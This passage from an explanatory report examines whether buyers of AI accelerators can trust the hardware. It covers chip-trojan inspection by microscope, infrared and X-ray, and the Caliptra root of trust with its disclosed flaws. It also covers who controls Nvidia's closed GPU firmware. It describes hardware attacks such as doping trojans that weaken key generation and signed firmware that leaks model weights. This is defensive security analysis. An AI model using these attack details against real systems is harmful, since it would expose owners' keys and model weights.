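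Open process design kits avoid the secrecy. SkyWater and the German research institute IHP each have a public kit for a 130-nanometre process, and GlobalFoundries has one for a 180-nanometre process. Designers who use these kits can publish the entire layout. If they also use open layout software and publish their settings, other people can in principle generate the same layout from the RTL and confirm that the two files match. This extends the check used for reproducible software builds to the file sent to the foundry. Anyone with a suitable microscope can then look for differences between the published layout and the finished chip, whose cells are much larger than those at 28 nanometres. Designers can also find look-alike cells by comparing the drawings in the kit, without taking a chip apart.

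These processes are far too old for a competitive accelerator, and that is unlikely to change soon. Andrew Huang estimated on bunniestudios in March 2026 that the open silicon ecosystem could take more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips. He was writing about small general-purpose chips, which are much easier to make than accelerators.

### From one square millimetre to 814

Examining an accelerator would also take much longer. The Bochum team needed 36 hours of microscope time for the 0.962 square millimetres of its 28-nanometre chip. The main die of Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, about 846 times the area. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,500 hours, or three and a half years. A government with 35 microscopes could finish in just over five weeks.

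That is probably optimistic, because the H100's circuits are much finer. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, which would raise the total to about 122,000 hours if the microscope spent the same time on each. For a 130-nanometre chip only 1.5 millimetres across, the University of Florida lecture gives imaging times from under a minute to almost 31 days, depending on the settings.

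False alarms would increase as well. Even with the improved method of Dorschel and colleagues, the 28-nanometre chip produced about 95 false alarms per square millimetre for replaced cells. At that rate, a die the size of the H100's would produce about 77,000. A person who spent a minute on each would need 160 eight-hour days to check them all.

If the buyer suspects the foundry, fully examining one or two chips may be enough, because an altered mask puts the same trojan in every chip made with it. Becker told COMPAMED that checking a few random chips from a production batch could rule out trojans with high probability. The buyer should choose the samples from its own delivery, since a dishonest foundry could keep a second set of masks for one customer.

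A few samples are much less useful against someone who swaps individual chips. If an attacker has swapped 1 per cent of a large shipment, each chip the buyer examines has a 99 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that *n* examinations all miss the attack is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent only after about 298 chips. Examining a chip destroys it, so at an assumed price of $30,000 each, this would cost the buyer almost $9 million. If the attacker had altered only one chip in a shipment of 10,000, the same 298 examinations would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

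Those figures also hold only if each examination is thorough enough to recognise a tampered chip. Imaging 298 dies completely at the Bochum team's speed would take a year with 1,000 microscopes. A buyer could use that kind of examination to check for a tampered mask, but checking for tampering by couriers would require a method that can test every chip without destroying it.

### What infrared light can rule out

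Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of this light. Huang used both facts to develop Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) inspection. He removes the infrared filter from a digital camera, shines infrared light on the back of the chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest layers of metal. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than in visible-light photography, but an exposure of several seconds makes up for that.

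The chip can stay on its circuit board if its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as in many phone chips. The H100's main die also has its back towards the cooler, so an owner could in principle photograph it after removing the cooler. The memory stacks beside it would be harder to check, because each contains several stacked chips and the metal in the top one would block the view.

The method can show details as small as about a micron (1,000 nanometres). A logic gate made at 28 nanometres is roughly 0.8 microns tall, so the gates blur together. Larger structures such as memory blocks and input circuits remain visible. A photograph could therefore reveal a completely different chip or a large added circuit, but not a swap between two gates.

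Huang suggests combining photographs with self-tests, in which a chip tests its own logic and reports a checksum, a number that depends on all the results. A trojan might include extra circuits that supply the correct checksum, but the more of the chip's internal state the test includes, the larger those circuits have to be. Huang roughly estimates, without experimental results, that a few bits of state at 28 nanometres would make the extra circuits cover several square microns, which would change how that part of the chip reflects infrared.

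He has since used infrared images to look for hidden memory in the Baochip-1x security chip. TSMC makes the chip in a 22-nanometre process, and its package lets infrared light reach the silicon. A secure computer may erase or hash all its memory when it starts, so that no malicious code can survive there. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang explains that an attacker could get around this by adding a few kilobytes of memory that stay disconnected until a program sends a secret sequence of numbers. The chip would be no larger, and the extra power would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between chips.

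The images can't show individual memory cells, but they do show the circuits that every block of memory needs to select, read and write its cells. Huang found the same number of memory blocks in the images as in the published RTL. He then checked whether someone could have enlarged one of the blocks.

One of them stores 1,024 numbers of 32 bits each. The image shows 16 column circuits on each side of a central strip, one for each bit, so any additional columns would be obvious. The rows are too fine to count, but each holds four numbers, and the block already uses every address that ten binary digits can express. An extra row built with the foundry's standard memory designs would need an eleventh digit and larger selection circuits, which would also be visible.

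A foundry insider could draw a custom block with a hidden row of memory. Huang first calls the chance of spotting this a coin toss, then says it would definitely be detectable in an older process and probably at 22 nanometres. He concludes that inspection reduces the memory an attacker could hide from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes at most. A 128-bit encryption key would still fit, since it takes only 16 bytes, but the attacker would also have to hide the logic that copies the key and later leaks it.

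Huang's check needs the RTL but not the layout, so it is good evidence that publishing RTL alone can help a buyer examine a finished chip. A buyer of a closed chip could count its memory blocks but wouldn't know how many there should be. The check does not cover the Baochip's internal bus, USB interface and analogue circuits, which are still closed. Huang argues that these parts carry data without processing it, so a buyer can test whether what goes in at one end comes out at the other. He admits that this test can't rule out a backdoor in those parts.

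Such a tight limit would be harder to get for an accelerator, which has much more memory. In an accelerator with 10,000 memory blocks, hiding one 16-byte row in each would give a foundry 160 kilobytes. The equipment also matters. Fail Sec Labs took the Baochip images with an expensive laser microscope, and according to Huang, a home-made infrared camera shows many of the same details less clearly.

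### X-rays and the PyXL reports

X-rays can show much smaller details than infrared. In X-ray ptychography, researchers move a sample through a narrow beam so that the illuminated spots overlap, and record the X-ray scattering pattern at each spot. Software then reconstructs an image that fits all of the patterns. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional image. The beam usually comes from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

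In 2024 a group led by the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used this method to image part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to see individual transistors. The group replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which let it correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour.

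The sample was less than 5 microns across. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the researchers had cut it out of the chip with a focused ion beam. The X-rays left the sample intact, but cutting it out destroyed the chip.

Some news reports gave a different impression. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new x ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* describes a non-destructive method called PyXL whose resolution had improved from 19 nanometres to 4. Largely the same group had introduced PyXL, short for ptychographic X-ray laminography, in *Nature Electronics* in 2019. Tom's Hardware relied on an IEEE Spectrum article. Hettinga's *X-Ray Upgrade Can See Transistors in 3D* quotes that article as saying that the new method "builds on" PyXL. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm resolution*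 (2024) also calls laminography the team's previous technique.

In an experiment published in 2017, the group cut out a pillar 11 microns wide so that the X-ray beam could reach it from every side. Physics World reported that the researchers hoped to image whole chips by laminography instead. In PyXL, the flat chip rotates while X-rays strike it at an angle, so nobody has to cut out a piece. This matters to anyone who wants to use the chip afterwards. The 4-nanometre image came from a tiny cut-out sample, so it does not show that PyXL can reach the same resolution on a whole chip.

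More recent experiments still involve compromises. *BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg, using three-dimensional pixels 8.8 nanometres wide. The chip first had to be exposed and thinned from the back. With a laboratory machine, a buyer would not need to send chips to a synchrotron, but the one in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray tomography* (2026) has a resolution of about 80 nanometres. That is enough to trace some of the wiring in a modern accelerator, but not to show its transistors.

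Synchrotrons are also slow to scan large areas. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging with minimal data acquisition*, researchers spent 12.5 hours scanning a 25-by-93-micron piece of a 16-nanometre chip. A single step of the conventional reconstruction then took 362 hours on eight GPUs, so the researchers were developing a faster method. At that scanning speed, an area the size of the H100's main die would need about 500 years of beam time. But Anthony Levi, one of the scientists behind the 4-nanometre image, told USC Viterbi that with a few upgrades, including a stronger X-ray beam, there was "no real barrier" to offering chip imaging as a service.

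A buyer might get more from scanning a smaller part of the chip, such as the circuits that hold keys and check firmware. One square millimetre would take about 220 days at the same speed, or a little over two days if scanning became a hundred times faster. That seems a realistic use for X-rays if the buyer knows where those circuits are and can get their layout.

### Trojans that leave every shape unchanged

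A foundry can change how a transistor works without changing its shape, so *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) goes too far in claiming that "no trade secret or hardware trojan can hide from ptychographic X-ray laminography" (PyXL). In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues proposed trojans that alter only the doping, the impurities in the silicon. The attacker can make a transistor conduct all the time or not at all, which can fix a gate's output at 0 or 1. Huang notes that such a change would be invisible to ptychography and infrared inspection, and to electron microscopes as inspectors normally use them.

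An ordinary factory test would catch many gates that are stuck at one value, because their outputs would be wrong. An attacker would therefore look for a circuit whose correct output nobody can predict, such as a random number generator. If a chip generates 128-bit keys and the attacker has fixed 96 of the bits, each key still looks random to the owner, particularly if another circuit scrambles the bits afterwards. But the attacker has to guess only 32 bits, and an ordinary computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

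Electron microscopes can detect differences in doping if the laboratory prepares the sample and sets up the instrument specifically for this. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniformly good images of an entire die to be costly and difficult to obtain, and suggest the method as an additional check for the most sensitive chips. The doping attack is also harder to carry out than swapping cells in a file, because it normally needs someone who controls the manufacturing process. That may reassure a buyer worried about a hacker or a courier, but not one who distrusts the foundry or the government that can give it orders. Such a buyer would need a design that limits what a dishonest foundry can achieve.

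### A test that would settle it

The experiments so far used older chips, small samples or changes that nobody had built into silicon. A more convincing test would use a chip made in a process close to those of current accelerators. People who know which cells look alike would plant the trojans before manufacture, including altered wiring and doping as well as swapped cells. Inspectors would receive the layout and a mixture of clean and altered chips, then report how many trojans they found, how many false alarms they checked and how long the inspection took. The test chip could be a few square millimetres, since the inspection time for a larger one is fairly easy to estimate.

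A second team should get the same chips with only the RTL and have to return the chips in working order. If it found nearly as many trojans as the first team, publishing RTL would be much more useful to buyers than the present evidence suggests. If it found only the large ones, as seems more likely, buyers who distrust the foundry should put less effort into asking vendors for source code and more into getting access to the layout.

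## Can an open security block vouch for a closed accelerator?

An accelerator with a secret design can still contain a small part whose design is public. Caliptra, for example, is a root of trust that chipmakers can build into large data-centre chips such as processors, accelerators and storage controllers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project. In December 2022 it joined CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware, according to RISC-V International's *CHIPS Alliance Welcomes the Caliptra Open Source Root of Trust Project* (2022). Both the RTL and the firmware are public. Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits, but it is built into a larger chip, whereas OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate chip. Caliptra mainly records which firmware the surrounding chip has loaded and signs a report of it.

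Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust Into Every Chip* explains that chipmakers' own roots of trust differed in what they protected, and that data centres made up for this with separate security chips on the motherboard. But according to version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, an attacker with reasonable skill can get past a separate chip's checks by putting a device on the wires that connect it to the rest of the machine. Wires inside a chip are much harder to reach.

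### From a secret in the fuses to a signed report

Caliptra follows DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard under which each program receives a secret that depends on its own hash and on what started before it. After power-on, the sequence is:

1. The hardware reads the device secret. The factory burned it into fuses in scrambled form, and the hardware unscrambles it with a key built into its circuits. It derives the chip's permanent identity key from the secret and then erases the unscrambled copy.
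2. Caliptra's ROM derives a second identity key, which the owner can renew, and waits for Caliptra's own firmware. This has two parts, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware.
3. The ROM checks the signatures on this firmware. It then mixes the current secret with the hash of the first mutable code and a record of the chip's security state, for example whether debugging is unlocked. The result is a new secret and a new pair of keys.
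4. The first mutable code repeats the step with the hash of the runtime firmware. It hands over the newest secret and withholds its own.
5. The runtime firmware checks and records the firmware for the rest of the chip, and answers requests for attestation.

Let *S₀* be the secret behind the renewable identity key, *h* a hash, and *f* a function that mixes a secret with other data and that nobody can run backwards. The next two secrets are:

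*S₁ = f(S₀, h(first mutable code), security state)*

*S₂ = f(S₁, h(runtime firmware))*

An intruder who alters the first mutable code therefore changes both secrets. The altered code can't sign with the original code's keys or derive *S₀* from its own secret.

A customer who has never seen these keys needs some reason to accept them, so each stage signs a certificate for the next one.

| Certificate for | Who or what signs it | What it adds |
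|---|---|---|
| Permanent identity key | The vendor, during manufacture | The vendor recognises this chip |
| Renewable identity key | Permanent identity key | The key belongs to the same chip |
| First mutable code's key | Renewable identity key | Hash of that code, version numbers, debugging state, hashes of the vendor's and owner's public keys |
| Runtime firmware's key | First mutable code's key | Hash of the runtime firmware |
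| Keys for other parts of the chip | Runtime firmware's key | An identity for each part that needs one |

The ROM hashes the first mutable code and signs its certificate before that code runs, so malicious code can't put a false hash in its own certificate. To falsify that hash, an attacker has to corrupt an earlier stage, and the earliest is the ROM, which nobody can rewrite. When a customer asks for attestation, the runtime firmware signs the recorded hashes, and the customer's software checks them much as it would an H100's report.

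In step 5, Caliptra checks the accelerator's other firmware. This is subsystem mode in the specification, which also allows an older, passive mode where Caliptra checks only its own firmware. The accelerator's closed ROM then hashes the next program and sends the hash to Caliptra, and each program does the same for the one after it. Caliptra can store eight hashes before its runtime firmware starts. If the accelerator sends more, attestation has to stay off until the next cold start.

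### The vendor's signature and the owner's

Caliptra's firmware needs two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the owner. The factory burns hashes of the vendor's public keys into fuses, so the chip only ever accepts that vendor's firmware. The owner's public key normally arrives inside the firmware file. Caliptra reads it at a cold start, keeps it until the power goes off, and includes its hash in the certificate for the first mutable code.

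An intruder could therefore take genuine vendor firmware, sign it with their own key and pose as the owner. The chip would start, but its certificates would contain the hash of the intruder's key instead of the owner's. A vendor can prevent this by adding fuses that store the hash of the owner's key, and Caliptra then refuses firmware that wasn't signed with that key. The specification makes these fuses optional, so a buyer would have to ask for them.

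The second signature gives an owner a veto. If a government ordered the vendor to issue a hostile version of Caliptra's firmware, the vendor could not install it on chips with the owner's key in their fuses unless the owner also signed it. But the owner can't install anything without the vendor's signature either, which is the co-signing that Google wanted to avoid with OpenTitan. The veto's value also depends on how well the owner understands what it is signing. Caliptra's source is public, so an owner can read it before signing, but an owner asked to approve closed firmware for the accelerator has little information beyond the vendor's description.

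### Version 2.1 and who uses it

The first version of Caliptra handled identity and measurement, as Microsoft's Bryankel (2025) explains in *Caliptra 2.1*. Version 2 added the subsystem, with a second control processor for the vendor's own start-up code. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that October, also supports ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, and ML-KEM, a related method for agreeing on secret keys. Each certificate Caliptra generates now carries both a conventional and an ML-DSA signature. When ownership is transferred, the new owner's signature can replace the previous owner's.

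The same release contains L.O.C.K., a scheme that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to manage the keys of self-encrypting storage drives. It isolates the keys in hardware and lets a drive produce a signed statement that it has erased its data. A laboratory that stores model weights on such drives would benefit even if its accelerators contained no Caliptra.

SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported early on, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would probably require the block in all compute, networking, memory and storage controller chips they bought for their data centres. Four years after the project's launch, there are few public confirmations of its use, and no vendor appears to have confirmed it in an accelerator on sale.

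AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" among the security features of a server processor, and Axiado has built Caliptra into a server-management chip, which it demonstrated with AMD's processors. Neither product is an accelerator. The AMD processor is probably Venice, because StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* describes a very similar set of new features. AMD's list gives LMS as the only post-quantum signature method, which suggests that the processor uses a version of Caliptra older than 2.1.

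For its MI350P accelerator, AMD advertises secure boot and a DICE identity. Caliptra could provide both, but so could other circuits, because DICE is a public standard. Nvidia describes the switch systems for its GB200 accelerators as storing their identity keys in an internal root of trust, an external one or a standard security chip, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia. This description doesn't identify the circuits either. MacDonald and colleagues count Caliptra among the open roots of trust now in production but name no product. A vendor may use Caliptra without advertising it, but a buyer who isn't told can't make use of its openness. For now, Caliptra in an accelerator is therefore something to demand in a contract.

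### Signed firmware with a hidden function

Suppose a state does buy accelerators with Caliptra in subsystem mode. The vendor issues release 12 of the main control processor's firmware, with a hash that begins 5d20. An engineer at the vendor has added a routine that waits for a network request containing a particular 128-bit number and then copies the model's weights into outgoing traffic. The vendor signs the release, perhaps without knowing about the routine.

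When the accelerator starts, Caliptra confirms that the vendor authorised the firmware, records its hash, 5d20, and allows the control processor to run it. The state's software then asks for attestation. Every signature is valid, every certificate leads back to the vendor, debugging is locked, and 5d20 matches the reference value that the vendor published. The attestation is correct, but when somebody sends the 128-bit number a week later, the weights still leak out of the facility.

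Caliptra has worked as its designers intended, but the state can compare the measurement 5d20 only with the vendor's list, as with Nvidia's own attestation. If the source were public and the build reproducible, an independent reader could look for the routine.

The result changes if the attacker does something else:

| Attack | What happens | Does Caliptra catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware with a hidden function | It runs, and the report is accurate | No |
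| Altered firmware without a valid signature | Caliptra refuses to authorise it | Yes |
| An old signed release with a known flaw | Caliptra refuses its own old firmware if the fuses rule that version out; otherwise the report shows the old hash | Yes, if the vendor updates the minimum version or the customer checks hashes |
| A cloned device without the secret | It can't produce the right signatures | Yes |
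| A cloned device with a stolen secret | Its signatures look genuine | Not by itself |
| A changed circuit outside the block | The report stays the same | No |

In passive mode, whether the customer can detect altered firmware depends on the accelerator's closed circuits. The customer sees an unfamiliar hash if the accelerator's ROM hashes the altered file correctly, but sees 5d20 if somebody has built the ROM to submit that value whatever it loads. The specification's threat table includes a chip that sends Caliptra manipulated measurements, but lists no countermeasure for it.

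A single fuse can also disable the version check that blocks old firmware releases. Caliptra records the fuse's setting in the certificate for the first mutable code, so a customer can detect this, but only by checking that field as well as the firmware's hash.

Caliptra can't detect a trojan in the memory controller because it hashes files, not circuits. A trojan inside Caliptra would be worse, since it could sign a false report with the real key.

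Caliptra therefore mostly stops attackers who lack the vendor's cooperation, such as a courier who replaces firmware or a data-centre employee who reinstalls a vulnerable release. A laboratory renting accelerators in someone else's building has good reason to worry about such people, but a state that distrusts the vendor gains much less from Caliptra.

### When the report itself was wrong

In August 2026 the project disclosed a flaw that could make the attestation false. The flaw affects versions 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 of the ROM in subsystem mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. When Caliptra updates its firmware without a full restart, the ROM verifies the new file in temporary memory and then copies it to the memory it will run from. The ROM didn't check that the temporary memory was the protected area the vendor had set aside for this.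 An attacker could give it the address of an unprotected area, wait for the verification to succeed, and change the file before the copy. The altered firmware would then run while the attestation still contained the hash of the genuine file.

The attacker first needed control of the firmware on the neighbouring control processor, which is hard to get. But OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, published in June, that could have helped by letting an update for that processor skip Caliptra's verification. It affected version 2.1.0 of the runtime firmware and two older versions. On a chip with both flaws and a suitable unprotected memory, an attacker might have used the June flaw to prepare an attack through the August one. Owners can fix the June flaw by installing newer runtime firmware, but the August flaw is in the ROM, so it can't be removed from chips already made with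 it.

These cases come from a code base that outsiders and maintainers have examined closely. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers a Microsoft-commissioned review of version 0.9, conducted in August and September of that year. That review predates the subsystem and much of the present cryptography, so a buyer of a current chip can learn more from material from 2026.

MacDonald and colleagues reviewed all 295 changes to the core firmware between release 2.1.0 in March 2026 and 27 October. Those changes fixed the 34 known flaws, in about 37,000 lines of code, that the team used to test Mjolnir. Five of the flaws received public advisories, including the two above, and maintainers fixed another 22 without one. The remaining seven fixes strengthened defences, for example by erasing secrets from memory after use. Fifteen of the 34 flaws involved missing permission checks, weak authentication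 or signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it.

One of the 22 flaws directly affects attestation. When given a command to authorise a piece of firmware and record its hash, Caliptra verified one hash but recorded another, which the caller had supplied. Another flaw let someone unlock debugging if the fuses meant to hold the hash of the unlocking key were blank. Neither flaw would crash a chip or cause odd behaviour in ordinary use.

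Maintainers also confirmed 37 of Mjolnir's new findings in the runtime firmware, although some are probably the same flaw found in separate runs. They confirmed nine more in the code of the neighbouring control processor. Another part of the project, which derives identities for the accelerator's other components, had no open findings after its single scan. The search for flaws is not finished, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists work by lowRISC, Google and Microsoft on wider tests for version 2.2, covering the processor core and several of the encryption circuits.

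An accelerator's closed firmware could contain as many flaws as Caliptra, but its owner would have no list of them, so Caliptra's known flaws are not a strong reason to prefer closed designs. With Caliptra, a buyer can ask the vendor for the exact ROM version and look up its known flaws before signing a contract. The buyer should also ask which mode the accelerator uses, since passive mode avoids the August flaw but relies more heavily on closed circuits.

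### Inputs from the closed side

Caliptra's developers want chipmakers to use the RTL and firmware without modification. The specification doesn't cover how a chipmaker fits the block into the layout or protects the physical circuits, how a factory tests and initialises the finished chip, or attacks that involve opening the package. These omissions are reasonable for a design that many companies must be able to use on different manufacturing processes, but they include most of the places where a buyer of untrusted compute expects problems.

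Even an unmodified copy of Caliptra depends on the accelerator's circuits to supply the life-cycle state and signal whether debugging is unlocked. When Caliptra receives the unlock signal, it clears its real secrets and switches to well-known test values, so an unlocked chip can't pass for a locked one. The specification requires the vendor to send this signal whenever the accelerator enters a debugging state. If the vendor's circuits opened the accelerator's debugging port without sending it, Caliptra would keep its real secrets and certify that debugging was locked.

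A vendor can also unlock one of its own chips by signing a token. OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a flaw, rated low in severity, in which Caliptra didn't check which chip the token was for. Someone with access to the vendor's signing service could use a token issued for one chip to unlock another. The fix ties each token to a single chip, but the vendor still decides who gets a token.

### The factory and the device secret

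The risk that someone clones a device using a stolen secret starts in the factory. The specification allows the number in the fuses to come from Caliptra's own random number generator, a factory machine, or both. If a factory machine supplies the number (key injection), someone could steal a copy, or the machine's operator could burn the same number into several chips. The number in the fuses is scrambled, so a thief also needs the key that unscrambles it. But that key is built into the circuits and shared by a whole class of chips, so one leak would weaken the protection for all of them.

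A number generated inside Caliptra still has to be stored in the fuses, and the fuse controller belongs to the closed part of the chip. Caliptra writes the number to an address that the vendor chose during design. A controller designed to leak the number could save a second copy or send it to a tester. The required fields of the permanent identity certificate don't record which of the three methods the factory used, so a customer has to rely on the vendor's account.

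The factory also has to get each chip's permanent identity certified. Caliptra generates the key and a certificate request, which the factory's equipment sends to the vendor's signing machine. An attacker in between could substitute a request for their own key and obtain a genuine certificate for a fake device. Version 2 protects the request from being altered on the way, which the first version did not fully do.

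Caliptra's designers assume that such thefts can happen and give the owner a partial remedy. Each chip has two empty 16-byte slots in its fuses. When accelerators arrive, the owner can have each one fill a slot with new random data. After a restart, the renewable identity key depends on both the factory's secret and the new data, so a thief who copied only the factory's secret can't derive it.

Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 accelerators and someone in the factory has copied the secret from each one. The ministry fills one slot in each chip and records the new public keys. From then on, it accepts only attestations that lead back to a key on its list. The thief can still produce a valid permanent identity and use it to sign a renewable one, but the renewable identity's key won't be on the list.

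The ministry has to enrol the right devices, however. The thief could use the stolen secrets to answer in place of a real accelerator during enrolment, so the ministry can't rely on the vendor's certificate alone. It could connect each accelerator directly to an isolated computer in its own building, which would make remote impersonation difficult. A customer who rents accelerators in a distant data centre can't do this.

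The remedy is also limited to two slots, and a second-hand buyer may find both full. The chip would still work, but the earlier owner, or a repair shop that read the fuses, may know everything needed to imitate it. The slots help against a factory employee who copied a file of secrets. But new data goes through the same closed fuse controller as the old, so a vendor that designed the controller to leak secrets would get the new data too.

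### Four founders with a vote

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation about the project, says that Caliptra's technical committee consists of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and that major technical questions need a three-quarters vote. Any three founders can therefore overrule the fourth, and nobody else has a vote. All four are American, and two sell accelerators. Other companies may attend meetings, contribute code after signing an agreement, and build the block into their own chips.

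A foreign buyer should worry less about this committee than about the closed circuits. Anyone can read the changes the committee makes to the public RTL. A European or Indian accelerator designer could take a version it had reviewed, burn its own public keys into the fuses and run its own certificate authority, without asking the founders to approve any firmware. The committee has more influence over what goes into future versions and how soon. Outsiders who want a feature that doesn't suit the founders may have to develop and maintain it themselves.

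Every certificate chain for a device's identity currently starts with the vendor, and operators who want to issue their own certificates have to negotiate a separate arrangement with each supplier. Engineers from Google and AMD were due to present a common method in October 2026. The device creates a new key and uses its existing attestation to prove that the key belongs to it. The data-centre operator or a tenant then issues the certificate. CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to adopt the method. Operators would then depend on the vendor-issued identity mainly at enrolment, though the vendor would still sign the firmware.

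## Who controls the drivers, the firmware and the signing keys?

Caliptra can record which firmware an accelerator loads, but whoever writes and signs the firmware decides what the accelerator does. A training run on an Nvidia GPU depends on four layers of Nvidia software, and Nvidia publishes the source code of only one.

Researchers usually write the training program in PyTorch, an open-source machine learning framework. PyTorch relies on CUDA, Nvidia's set of libraries and compilers for running general programs on its GPUs. Most of CUDA is closed-source, including the compiler that produces the GPU's machine code. Thompson hid his attack in a compiler. But CUDA's libraries run in user space, as ordinary programs under the owner's operating system, so an operator who distrusts them can cut them off from the network and log every file they open.

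The libraries pass their work to kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the Linux kernel and can access all of the server's memory. Nvidia has published the source code for these modules since May 2022 and decided in 2024 to install the open version by default (Armstrong 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). According to Nvidia's driver documentation, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with the open modules. The user-space files are closed and are the same whichever modules the owner installs. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a company developer said they knew of no plans to publish other parts of the software.

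The other two layers are inside the GPU. The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a RISC-V processor that starts up and manages the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts before the GSP and controls which firmware may run. Nvidia does not publish the source code for either processor's firmware.

### What moved into the firmware

The GSP, a processor inside the GPU, does work that the driver used to do on the server's processor. Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* gives speed as the reason, since the GSP can reach the hardware more quickly. The move also made the driver easier to publish. The technical blog threedots.ovh pointed out in 2022 that Nvidia could keep the moved code closed without having closed code in the Linux kernel.

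The blog compared file sizes in version 515 of the driver, the first with open modules. The main file of the closed kernel driver was 44 MB and its open equivalent was 6.3 MB, but the open driver also needs closed GSP firmware, which was 39 MB. These sizes are a rough guide to how much Nvidia kept closed, because the closed driver file also contained firmware for other processors in the GPU. The blog's listing of the GSP file shows only about 9.7 MB of machine code in its main program, and about 29 MB of data.

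The firmware has grown since then. Debian, a Linux distribution, lists an installed size of about 61 MB for version 550 of the GSP firmware, and the package for version 580 is just over 100 MB. Some of the growth presumably comes from supporting more generations of GPU.

Publishing the kernel modules still helped owners, because outsiders can now check them for hidden functions, which could read anything on the server. Firmware inside the GPU can also request data from the server's memory, but a server can restrict those requests with an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory a device may reach. No such circuit protects the model's weights from the GSP firmware, because the weights are in the GPU's own memory.

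### Why an open driver still loads signed firmware

The Linux kernel documentation describes how a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts:

1. The FSP starts from its ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's processor.
2. The driver waits for the FSP to finish its own checks. It then sends the location of a small loader program called the FMC, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
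3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks the main GSP firmware and starts it.

A programmer can rewrite the whole driver, but the driver only delivers the firmware files, and the GPU won't start firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. The driver also supplies the public key for the signature check, so the FSP presumably compares that key with a value fixed in the chip. Otherwise, an owner could sign firmware with a new key and supply the matching public key.

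Earlier generations had similar limits. The Linux kernel document *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes the small controllers that start GPUs of the Ampere generation and older. The hardware checks the signature on the most trusted code, and only that code can set up the GPU's write-protected memory. Such restrictions held back Nouveau, an open driver that volunteers wrote largely by reverse engineering. According to Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7*, Nouveau hadn't been able to control clock speeds well since the GeForce GTX 700 series, so newer cards ran slowly. Nouveau improved only by loading Nvidia's closed GSP firmware.

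The owner has some control over the GSP firmware because it is a file on the server's disk, which the driver loads each time it starts the GPU. Nvidia can't replace it remotely unless the owner installs the new version or a hidden function gives Nvidia access. An owner who keeps copies of a working driver and its firmware can go on using them after Nvidia stops deliveries. In effect, every owner can veto new firmware, much as Caliptra's owner signature allows, but can't read its source code.

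The interface between Nvidia's driver and firmware changes from version to version, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. An owner who refuses new firmware must therefore also keep the old driver, with any security flaws that Nvidia has fixed in later versions.

The FSP can also change some settings without a firmware update, including confidential computing mode and the links between GPUs. An owner who compares only firmware hashes could miss a changed setting.

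### Nouveau, Nova and nvdriver

Nouveau has supported Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2025. Airlie (2025), in *drm/nouveau*, added code for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and support for version 570.144 of the GSP firmware. This lets Linux start an H100 with an entirely open kernel driver, but it doesn't help much with training. According to the Nvidia developer on the forum, CUDA couldn't run on Nouveau. NVK, the open alternative to CUDA in user space, had not been tried on Hopper in mid-2025 because most of its developers had no Hopper GPU, according to Collabora's *mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for nouveau users*.

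Nova, the planned successor, is a driver for GPUs that have a GSP, written in the Rust programming language, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*. Nvidia employees write much of it. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, show that it grew from 387 lines in Linux 6.15 to 10,127 in the first test version of 6.19.

In January 2026 Nvidia engineer Hubbard reported that a set of 30 proposed driver changes had passed tests on a Blackwell desktop card (Hubbard, 2026, *gpu*). Hubbard said the H100 "might work" but hadn't tested it, and hadn't begun to consider Blackwell's data-centre chips. By June the Nova driver's code for starting both generations through the FSP was ready for Linux 7.2 (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*). The developers then turned to sharing one GPU among several virtual machines. Maldonado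 expected part of that work in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6 (Maldonado, 2026, *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*).

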